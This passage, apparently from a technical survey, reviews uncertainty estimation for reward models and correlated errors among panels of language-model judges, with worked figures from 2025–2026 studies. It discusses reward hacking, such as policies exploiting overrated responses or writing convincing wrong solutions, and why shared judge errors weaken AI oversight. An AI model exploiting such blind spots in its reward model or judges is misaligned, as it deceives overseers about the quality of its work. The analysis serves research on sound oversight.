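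Part of the gain comes from formatting. The policy was instructed to put its final number after four hash marks, and Yu and colleagues note that choosing by novelty alone at least filters out responses in the wrong format. In one of their examples, the penalty moved a long, wrong solution without the marks from first in the reward model's ranking of 1,000 responses to 996th, and moved a short, correct solution with the marks from 976th to first. Formatting may also explain the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of its questions are multiple-choice, so guessing should score higher than 1.7%. The reward model was therefore probably choosing responses whose answers the checker couldn't read.

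The problem in that example was about a pet shop with three cages of 10 hamsters and three cages of 5 guinea pigs, and the policy correctly wrote 3 × 10 = 30, 3 × 5 = 15 and 30 + 15 = 45. Another correct answer might be in Welsh and pair each hamster cage with a guinea pig cage to get three lots of 15, which also makes 45. A third answer might copy the usual English layout, including the hash marks, but add 30 and 15 to get 55. A novelty penalty would probably favour this wrong answer over the unfamiliar Welsh one, since a single wrong digit hardly changes how typical the text is. Yu and colleagues do not report how well novelty separates right answers from wrong ones when both follow the format.

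The penalty barely helped when the small network predicted the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's activity, and accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Making the small network better at its prediction task also hurt results, because it then predicted unusual responses well too. The novelty score therefore depends on how limited the small network is, as well as on how far a response is from the training data.

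The paper proves that the penalty beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear setting. The proof assumes that the learned and true rewards agree in every direction the familiar data cover, and that the true reward does not depend on any other direction. All of the reward model's errors then come from unfamiliar directions, so an ideal novelty score grows with exactly the features that cause them. In the length example, the familiar direction is feature 1. The overlong response (3, 0) lies entirely along it, so its ideal novelty score is zero, even lower than the Laplace estimate.

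The setting also does not reproduce the decline it is meant to explain. In this setting, ordinary best-of-n reaches a fixed fraction of the best possible reward, for example 71% if the misleading features contribute as much variance as the true ones. Its true reward therefore keeps rising with n, though more slowly than the best possible reward, as it does when the errors are plain noise.

### A reward model that outputs its own confidence

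Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train the reward model to output a confidence directly. Before scoring a response, it reads up to 64 example comparisons that show what the user prefers. It then gives each response a utility and a confidence. For a pair, these define a Beta distribution over the probability that the first response wins. The difference in utility sets its mean, μ, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the confidences set its concentration, τ:

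variance = μ(1 − μ) / (τ + 1)

In principle, this can distinguish a fair coin from a coin of unknown bias. With a mean of 50%, a concentration of 2 makes every probability equally likely, while a concentration of 100 gives a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points.

The training objective does not teach the model to make that distinction, however. It rewards the distribution for predicting the label and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. The weight on that penalty, w, falls as the number of examples rises. Hong and colleagues prove that for a single labelled pair the best concentration is

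τ = 2 + 1/w

The content of the pair doesn't appear in this formula. Noisy labels don't change it either. If similar pairs go to the first response a share p of the time, the same calculation gives

best distribution = Beta(1 + p/w, 1 + (1 − p)/w)

and its concentration is still 2 + 1/w. With eight examples and their preferred setting, w is 0.0125, so the ideal concentration is 82 for every pair. A pair on which people are evenly split and a pair about which the model has no idea would both get a mean near 50% and the same concentration. A trained network won't reach this ideal exactly, so its confidence outputs may vary and could carry some information about error. The experiments do not test whether confidence is lower on the pairs the model gets wrong.

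Hong and colleagues report good calibration, but they use the word for how closely the model's preferences match the mix of preferences in its examples. They reversed a share of the example comparisons and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. On moral dilemmas, the average gap between the two shares fell from 9.9 percentage points with eight examples to 7.6 with 64. This ability is useful because it lets people specify what they want from a reward model without retraining it. But it doesn't show that the model is less certain when it is wrong, and when the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the model followed them in up to 89% of cases.

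For reinforcement learning, they multiply the utility by a transformed confidence that is always positive. Lower confidence therefore moves the score toward zero, which lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. A response with a utility of −2 and a confidence of 3 scores −6, and halving the confidence raises its score to −3. A policy could therefore improve the score of a bad response by lowering the model's confidence that it's bad.

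In their test, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this reward solved 53.8% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% for one trained on an ordinary reward model. The difference is about one standard error. The version with confidence solved 50.2% when the pull towards the uniform distribution was stronger.

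## A 2026 comparison of uncertainty methods on held-out data

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two uncertainty methods, and each experiment used its own data and gold standard, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. *RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same training and test data. It also counts how often a reward model is confident and wrong, which is the most harmful kind of mistake for anyone relying on its uncertainty estimates.

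### Four methods and one definition of confidence

Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u. The four are:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which adjust every layer of the language model;
- Monte Carlo dropout, with 20 random masks;
- a Bayesian linear head, using a simplified form of the Laplace approximation.

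Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same response through the network several times, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. The researchers applied it to a policy trained directly on preference pairs, which has no scoring layer. Its implicit reward is

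r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

so a response scores highly if training has made it much more likely.

Every score then gets an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is 2 for the head ensemble and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The reward model counts as confident about a comparison if the two intervals don't overlap:

|r₁ − r₂| > β(u₁ + u₂)

Suppose two responses score 3 and 1, and β is 2. If both uncertainties are 0.4, each interval extends 0.8 on either side of its score. The intervals don't overlap, so the preference is classed as confident. Raising both uncertainties to 0.6 widens this to 1.2 on either side, which makes the intervals overlap and the preference uncertain.

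### Equal calibration with different confident errors

In an invented example, two reward models each judge 100 comparisons. Each model always gives its preferred response an 80% chance of winning and is confident in 50 of the comparisons.

| | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| Model B | 35 | 15 | 45 | 5 |

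Both models are right 80 times and have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But model B is wrong in 30% of the comparisons it is confident about and 10% of the others, so relying on its uncertainty is worse than ignoring it. A trainer who kept only the confident preferences would keep 5 errors with model A and 15 with model B.

*RewardUQ* also measures the calibration of the intervals, converting them into upper and lower bounds on the probability that a response wins. A group of predictions adds to the calibration error if the actual frequency of wins falls outside the group's average bounds. This measure doesn't distinguish the two models either. Suppose the bounds run from 64% to 90% for confident comparisons and from 35% to 97% for the rest. The actual frequencies are 90% and 70% for model A, and 70% and 90% for model B. All four lie within the bounds.

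The researchers therefore rank models by a score that uses the four cells:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong preferences, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident preferences in each group. Model A scores 0.40 and model B scores 0.

The score can still favour a model with more confident errors. Suppose a third model is also right 80 times, but is confident in 70 of its right preferences and 12 of its wrong ones. It scores 0.50, higher than model A, although it makes more than twice as many confident errors and 15% of its confident preferences are wrong, compared with 10% for model A. Someone who wants many usable labels might accept that, but model A looks safer for discounting doubtful scores during training.

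### The starting model mattered more than the method

The researchers built reward models on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models. They tested the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computation. They trained the models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

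The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model made a larger difference. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble keep the language model frozen, and they did much better when that model was already a reward model. On ordinary Qwen3 models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the network's features to the task.

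This is useful advice, since most earlier work started from general-purpose models. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty itself, because the ranking score also rises with accuracy. If model A became right 90 times out of 100 but was still confident in the same shares of its right and wrong preferences, its score would rise from 0.40 to 0.46. The Skywork models had learned from about 26 million comparisons, roughly 100 to 400 times as many as the experiment added, which gave them a large advantage in accuracy. The researchers report that these models also had a better balance of confident right and confident wrong preferences.

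The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The confident-and-wrong rate fell with model size, but more slowly than the confident-and-right rate rose. Even with fewer confident errors, the larger models' uncertainty may have flagged a smaller share of the errors that remained. For example, if errors fall from 20 to 10 per 100 comparisons and confident errors fall only from 10 to 8, the confident share of errors rises from 50% to 80%. The evidence for overconfidence is mixed, because in the calibration results for Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller models tended to be slightly overconfident when they were certain.

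Calibration looked good with all four methods. ECE generally stayed below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04, apart from a sharp rise for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers had chosen each method's settings by rejecting any with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on about 1,000 validation comparisons, then picking the remaining setting with the best ranking score. This procedure is sensible, but it means the results show only that calibration carried over reasonably well to a different test set. The methods may be less well calibrated without such a filter.

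The researchers did not train a policy against these reward models, because they wanted to measure the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Their confident-and-wrong rates therefore apply to ordinary responses, and could be much higher on responses from a policy trained to score well.

### Building an interval from calibration examples

*RewardUQ* sets the width of its intervals by choosing β. Conformal prediction instead sets the width from labelled examples, so that the intervals contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to reward models in a method called UARM. Its training data contain numerical ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between responses.

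1. Train the reward model to output several quantiles of the rating a response might get. With 11 quantiles there are 10 gaps between them, each of which should contain the rating 10% of the time. The loss for the 90% quantile penalises a guess that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is equally far too high. The median serves as the score.
2. Set aside some rated responses as a calibration set. For each, find how many neighbouring gaps are needed for the narrowest block of that many gaps to contain the actual rating.
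3. Sort these numbers. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration responses, take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 8.
4. Give every new response the narrowest block of 8 neighbouring gaps as its interval. The block will be wide if the reward model's quantiles for that response are far apart.

The guarantee is that

P(actual rating lies in the interval) ≥ 90%

The guarantee holds even if the quantiles are poor. If the new response is drawn in the same way as the 99 calibration responses, its number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and test cases would not change their joint distribution.

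This guarantee holds only on average over responses. Intervals could contain the true rating for every ordinary response and miss it for every strange one, and still achieve 90% coverage if one response in ten is strange. A simpler conformal method finds the error that 90% of calibration scores stay within, and extends the interval that far above and below every new score. Its coverage is correct, but all its intervals have the same width, so the widths don't indicate which scores are wrong.

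Pan and colleagues prove the stronger result that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response as the calibration set grows. The proof assumes that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones for nearly every response, and that each rating distribution has a single peak. The first assumption already implies most of the conclusion, since correct quantiles would give correct intervals without calibration. The quantiles also describe the full spread of ratings, so a wide interval may reflect aleatoric uncertainty rather than a lack of data.

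The experiments measure error tracking more directly. For each method, the researchers computed the mean squared error of the scores for the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
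| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

All three uncertainty methods picked out responses with smaller errors, and UARM did best. But the size of the improvement is hard to interpret, because each method also produces its own scores, and better scores would lower the error even if the uncertainty estimates were no better. Some responses are also easier to rate. On UltraFeedback, the half of responses the ensemble was most confident about had less than a third of the error of a random half, but the ensemble's scores explained only 63% of the variation in ratings there, compared with 56% in a random half. These figures imply that the ratings had a variance of about 1.3 in the confident half and 3.4 in a random half, so much of the drop in error came from choosing responses whose ratings varied less.

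### What training does to the guarantee

Pan and colleagues designed UARM for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. UARM multiplies the advantage by a weight that shrinks as the interval widens:

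weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

In the researchers' example, a verbose answer scores 20.0 and raises the average of its group of four to 9.0. A helpful answer that scores 8.0 then gets an advantage of −0.15, while the verbose one gets +1.66. If the verbose answer has a very wide interval, its weight falls close to zero and training stops reinforcing it. However, the average remains 9.0, so training still makes the helpful answer less likely.

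*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing responses in pairs and giving less weight to a pair if either interval is wide. The helpful answer beats the other two, whose scores add up to 8, by a total of 8 points and loses to the verbose one by 12. Its advantage becomes positive once the comparison with the verbose answer gets less than two thirds of the weight given to each of the other two.

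Both methods need interval widths that remain informative during training. UARM calibrates its intervals once, on responses from the reward model's training data. As the policy changes, its responses stop being exchangeable with the calibration set, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such a shift may make the intervals less reliable. They state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments include no policy training.

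Best-of-n selection can undermine the guarantee even if the policy never changes, because it favours overrated responses. If 5% of responses have a true rating below their interval, and these errors are independent, a set of 16 responses contains at least one such response 56% of the time.

Reweighting the calibration examples can correct for a known shift. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce a certain response, that example counts three times. The cost is that fewer examples do most of the work. For best-of-n, N calibration examples are worth about

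N(2n − 1) / n²

ordinary ones. A set of 1,000 is worth about 121 examples for n = 16, and only two for n = 1,000.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that using the intervals to choose a policy makes the policy depend on the calibration data, which invalidates the usual guarantee. They restore a guarantee by limiting how much more likely the new policy can make any response than a policy already known to be safe. They set this limit using calibration data from the safe policy, according to how much risk the user accepts. The method requires labels that show which of the safe policy's responses violated the user's constraints.

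Lee and colleagues allow the policy to change and recalculate the weights at each step. They reduce each response to a few features of a language model's judgment of it, and estimate how much more common each combination of features has become. This needs no new labels, but it assumes that responses judged alike have about the same distribution of true quality before and after training, which is doubtful when the policy is exploiting the judge. If the policy has learned to write wrong solutions that look convincing, one of them may get the same judgment as a correct solution from the calibration set, and the method would then give it the same interval.

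### Different scores for equally good answers

RewardBench, like most reward-model benchmarks, treats one response in each comparison as better, so it can't test whether a reward model confidently prefers one of two equally good answers, where the correct probability is 50%. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this error oversensitivity and find that it is common.

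One prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, an earlier reward model in the Skywork series, scored Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3. Both answers are correct, since Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah the men's doubles, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the 18-point gap implies that people would almost certainly prefer Djokovic. Farah also scored below Jack Sock (−18.8), who did not win a title that year.

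The researchers then tested four leading reward models on benchmark prompts with several acceptable answers. They treated two scores as equal if the gap between them was no more than a tenth of the spread for that prompt. Correct answers scored clearly above wrong ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but equally good answers received equal scores in only 35% to 45%. The figures for equal scores may be somewhat too low, because the researchers also counted all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad.

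To reduce oversensitivity, they group responses with similar scores and give every response in a group the same reward. They run each response through the reward model four times with 2% dropout to estimate the standard deviation of its score. Two responses can share a group only if

P(|r₁ − r₂| < Δ) > p*

For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 points and p* is 0.8. On Skywork V1, grouping raised the share of equally good answers that received equal rewards from 42% to 53%, while the share of correct answers that scored above wrong ones fell from 99% to 97%. On another model, GRM, the first share rose from 41% to 79% and the second fell from 97% to 83%.

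Dropout probably contributes little to this. Averaging the four dropout scores without grouping did not help, and taking 12 samples instead of 4 barely changed the grouping. Greater uncertainty also makes the rule less likely to group two responses. If both score 5 and each has a standard deviation of 1, their true scores are almost 100% likely to be within 10 points of each other, so they can share a group. If each standard deviation is 10, the probability is only 52%, and the rule does not group them. The improvement must therefore come mainly from ignoring gaps smaller than Δ, which the researchers chose using 13 handwritten prompts.

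Reward models are usually trained without dropout, and Viswanathan and colleagues note that the spread of scores across dropout runs is then not an exact estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The runs also share the same trained weights, so a learned preference for famous players could affect all of them.

Grouping did help in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against each reward model, with weak and strong KL penalties, and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. Grouped scores gave better results than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers counted none as significantly worse. On the MATH benchmark, where the untrained model scored 47.2%, training with the reward model ArmoRM and the strong KL penalty reduced accuracy to 20.8% with raw scores and 45.1% with grouped scores. Training on grouped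 scores was not always stable, though. With Skywork V2 and the same penalty, average accuracy on MATH was 51.6% for raw scores and 33.4% for grouped scores, because one of the three grouped runs collapsed and began answering the example questions in the prompt.

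## Why disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they share

Many developers now use a panel of language models from different companies to evaluate or train other models. Each panel member judges a response by giving it a grade, and the average grade serves as the reward. Developers assume that different judges make different mistakes, which makes a panel seem like a better source of disagreement than repeated runs of one network.

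In practice, the judges make many of the same mistakes, and Afrin and Shihab show that the judges' scores alone can't reveal these shared mistakes. The argument also applies to ensembles of trained reward models.

### Quality, shared error and private error

Suppose J judges score the same response on a common scale. Judge j's score is

scoreⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is judge j's private error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, that amount belongs to c. If only one judge does, it belongs to that judge's u. Assume that the errors average zero and are unrelated to one another. Each judge's total error, c + uⱼ, has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. Since two judges have only c in common, c has variance ρσ² and each private error has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

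The error of the panel's mean score is c plus the average of the private errors. Averaging divides the variance of the private errors by J but does nothing to c:

variance of the mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

To measure disagreement, one subtracts the panel's mean from each judge's score and averages the squares of the differences. Both q and c cancel in the subtraction, so only private error is left:

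expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The expected squared error of the judges' mean score and the expected variance among their scores add up to σ², the expected squared error of a single judge. If the judges share more of their errors while each stays as accurate as before, their mean becomes less accurate and they disagree less.

Afrin and Shihab's full model also gives each judge an offset for each prompt, which moves all of that judge's scores on the prompt by the same amount. Offsets therefore can't change which response scores highest, but they add to measured disagreement when they differ between judges.

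### Identical scores, different errors

Take any function h that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over all of them. Add h to quality and subtract it from the shared error:

q′ = q + h

c′ = c − h

Every judge's score stays the same, because

q′ + c′ + uⱼ = (q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

The mean, the minimum, the spread and anything else computed from the scores also stay the same, but the error of the mean has changed by h on every response. Since h could be almost anything, the scores can't show how large the shared error is or which responses it affects. Afrin and Shihab call this the identification limit.

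For example, five judges might all give a long essay 8 and a short one 6. The long essay may be two points better, or the essays may be equally good and every judge may add two points for length. Scoring more essays doesn't help if all the long ones get the same two extra points, and neither does adding judges with the same preference.

Despite this limit, disagreement can still be related to error. Shared and private errors may both grow on unfamiliar text, which would make disagreement a useful warning and may explain some of the weak correlations in earlier experiments. But researchers can only discover such a relationship by comparing the scores with something outside the panel, as Gleave and Irving did with their oracle. They would then have to assume that the relationship still holds for the responses of a policy trained against the panel.

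### Five judges worth little more than one

If five judges' errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and any two are correlated at 0.84, the variance of the mean's error is 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.872. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.93, compared with 1 for a single judge.

The five scores for a response, however, typically have a standard deviation of only √(1 − 0.84) = 0.4. Someone who assumed the judges were independent would divide this by √5 and conclude that the mean was accurate to within about 0.18 points, a fifth of its actual typical error. The spread also does not widen when the shared error is large. If all five judges overrate a response by two points, their scores still have a standard deviation of about 0.4.

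The number of independent judges whose mean would be equally accurate is

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

which is 5/4.36, or about 1.15, in this example. More judges barely help. As J grows, the standard deviation of the mean's error approaches √0.84, or about 0.92, and no number of judges brings it lower.

A correlation of 0.84 is high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among language-model judges, though for right-or-wrong verdicts rather than scores. The table compares five-judge panels with different correlations.

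| Correlation between judges | Error of the mean | Typical spread of scores | Effective number of judges | Error with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.92 |

The panel whose members disagree most has the most accurate mean. A developer who chooses between two panels by how well their members agree could therefore pick the less accurate one.

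### Selecting and training on the panel's score

Optimisation favours responses with large upward errors, including shared ones. Suppose the panel picks the highest-scoring of K responses, as in best-of-n. If the tails of the errors are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and v is the variance of the mean's error, Afrin and Shihab prove that

expected overrating of the chosen response ≤ √(2v log K)

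apart from the panel's average offset on the prompt. For the five judges with a correlation of 0.84, the bound is about 2.5 points at K = 32.

The actual overrating is usually smaller. If quality and errors are normally distributed and quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the response this panel chooses is overrated by about 1.3 points on average, and its quality is 1.51 points above average. With a single judge, the overrating and the quality gain are both 1.46. With five independent judges, the overrating would be 0.38 and the gain 1.89. Compared with a single judge, the correlated panel reduces overrating by about a tenth and increases the quality gain by about 3%.

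In reinforcement learning, too, adding judges to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share, as the convergence theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* implies. Suppose every judge gives confident-sounding answers one extra point, and the KL penalty has strength 0.5. In the ideal result of training, this bias multiplies the odds of a confident-sounding answer by e², or about 7.4, whether the ensemble has five judges or 5,000.

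If the average score is unbiased, the policy approaches the best one possible as the panel grows, but the constant multiplying the theorem's 1/√n convergence rate can be very large. For scores between −1 and 1, its worst-case value is about 110 at a KL penalty strength of 0.5 and about 5 billion at 0.1, so the theorem guarantees little for a small panel under strong optimisation. The theorem also assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution, which only roughly describes a panel assembled from a few well-known models.

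### An audit of all 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to five judges on 320 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. The judges were trained reward models: three small DeBERTa models from the OpenAssistant project, one model based on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. They evaluated all 31 combinations, from single judges to the full panel, on the same sets of up to 32 solutions per problem. They used an exact-match check to determine which solutions were correct.

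The full panel chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced overrating. This is roughly what one would expect from judges that share much of their error.

Penalising disagreement did not reliably improve the selection of solutions. On the 120 test problems, with 32 solutions each, selecting by the mean of the five scores gave 12 correct solutions. Selecting by the minimum score, with an uncertainty penalty, or with weights based on the judges' error covariance gave 13 each, only one more. Using only the judge that had performed best on separate data gave nine.

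The audit is a weak test of these rules because the generator, SmolLM2, had only 360 million parameters and 3% of its attempts were correct. Only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct solution among the 32 generated. SmolLM2's mistakes were probably cruder than a modern model's, so the results don't show how well a panel would catch a subtle error in a mostly sound solution.

In a separate test with two small generators, four of the judges had an effective number of about 1.5, which implies an average correlation of 0.56. Afrin and Shihab measured error against a held-out Llama reward model. If that model has errors, they appear in every judge's measured error and can't be distinguished from error the judges share, so the true effective number may be higher.

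### How many votes nine judges are worth

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's choice as correct.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). In a simulation where the judges were just as accurate but made their errors independently, the majority vote was right on about 94%.

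All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Disagreement still helped predict errors. The panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous pairs and 63.1% of the others, so about 90% of its errors fell on pairs where at least one judge dissented. But those pairs made up 68% of the total, so a person checking them all would have read most of the data and still missed the 29 errors on unanimous pairs.

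Some of the shared error may come from the labels, because the sample was chosen to include many pairs on which people disagreed. Where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's effective number rose to 2.67. But it was only 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, which is the task closest to reward modelling. On RewardBench, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%.

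Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating the judges' error patterns from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Panels of ten people were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so human judges also share errors, but fewer of them.

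### Mixing developers

Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44 and pairs from different developers 0.39. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a clear drop in correlation may not prevent many shared errors. They asked pairs of models whether claims were true and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

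rate at which both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Making each model more accurate can reduce that share by more. If each accepts only 10% of false claims, both accept 4.2% of them at a correlation of 0.36.

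The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. With one method of reading each model's verdict from its internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Mixing families lowered the rate at which both models accepted a false claim only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate was 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. Some models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate than average, which offset part of the benefit, but after correcting for this, the gain was still at most about one percentage point.

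### Whether stronger models err more alike

Better judges make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set of questions and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

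More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. In the second collection, a regression implies that two models of average accuracy give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. If each is one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only about two percentage points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are both right 90% of the time will agree often even if their errors are independent, so the researchers compare observed agreement with the level expected by chance:

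similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their version uses the probabilities the models give each option and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

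Errors in the answer keys might explain some of this agreement. If a question's official answer is wrong, two models that give the right answer will agree and both be marked wrong, and this happens more often with accurate models. Neither study rules this out. Both also rely mainly on models answering questions, which is a different task from judging someone else's answer.

Shared errors affect how models judge one another. In Kim and colleagues' data, each model used as a judge marked other models' answers against its own. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models and found that the judges favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama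 model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

Kohli's results point the same way on a small scale. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of the fall comes from having two fewer judges, but the average correlation also rose, from 0.39 to about 0.44. All of these studies cover models released by 2025, so it is not known whether the trend continues among the strongest models of late 2026.

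### When every model fails at once

An effective number of judges summarises correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often the whole panel is wrong at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three could be wrong together 25% of the time, with exactly one wrong the rest of the time, each judge equally often. The same correlations would result if no judge were wrong 25% of the time and exactly two were wrong the rest of the time, each pair equally often, in which case all three would never be wrong together.

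*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fail together. All 67 models were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all be wrong on 2.3%. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five.

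The failures depended heavily on the question format. For each question in a sample of multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, no model answered ten of them correctly. Guessing probably explains some of this difference, because at least one of several dozen models is likely to pick the right option by luck. A dissenting vote in a large panel may also be a lucky guess, so dissent doesn't always mean that a judge has recognised the error.

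The counts are small, and the confidence interval for the mathematics result runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model was right on only 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems, which is low for models of that generation, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers. Chen acknowledges that the grader can penalise wordy responses.

Right-or-wrong correlations also understate how closely the models' underlying difficulties match in these data. On MATH-500, the models' records of right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.53, which rose to 0.78 after a standard correction that assumes a hidden, normally distributed score behind each record. The example with a correlation of 0.84 may therefore be less extreme for panels that give numerical scores than Kohli's 0.39 suggests.

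### The cost of identifying a shared error

The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error they share, but adding other information can. The most direct source is an outside anchor, such as an answer checker or a human rating, that measures quality separately from the panel. If the anchor has errors of its own, the panel's shared error looks larger than it is. With two anchors, one can estimate the panel's error from each and multiply the two estimates. The anchors' errors then cancel on average if they are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors.

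Afrin and Shihab used this method in the GSM8K audit to try to guarantee a limit on overrating. Their anchors were the exact-match check and a held-out Llama reward model, and they compared two solutions to each of 80 problems. The limit they obtained was valid but uninformative, because it was no tighter than the limits already set by the range of possible scores. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, while the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. That allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

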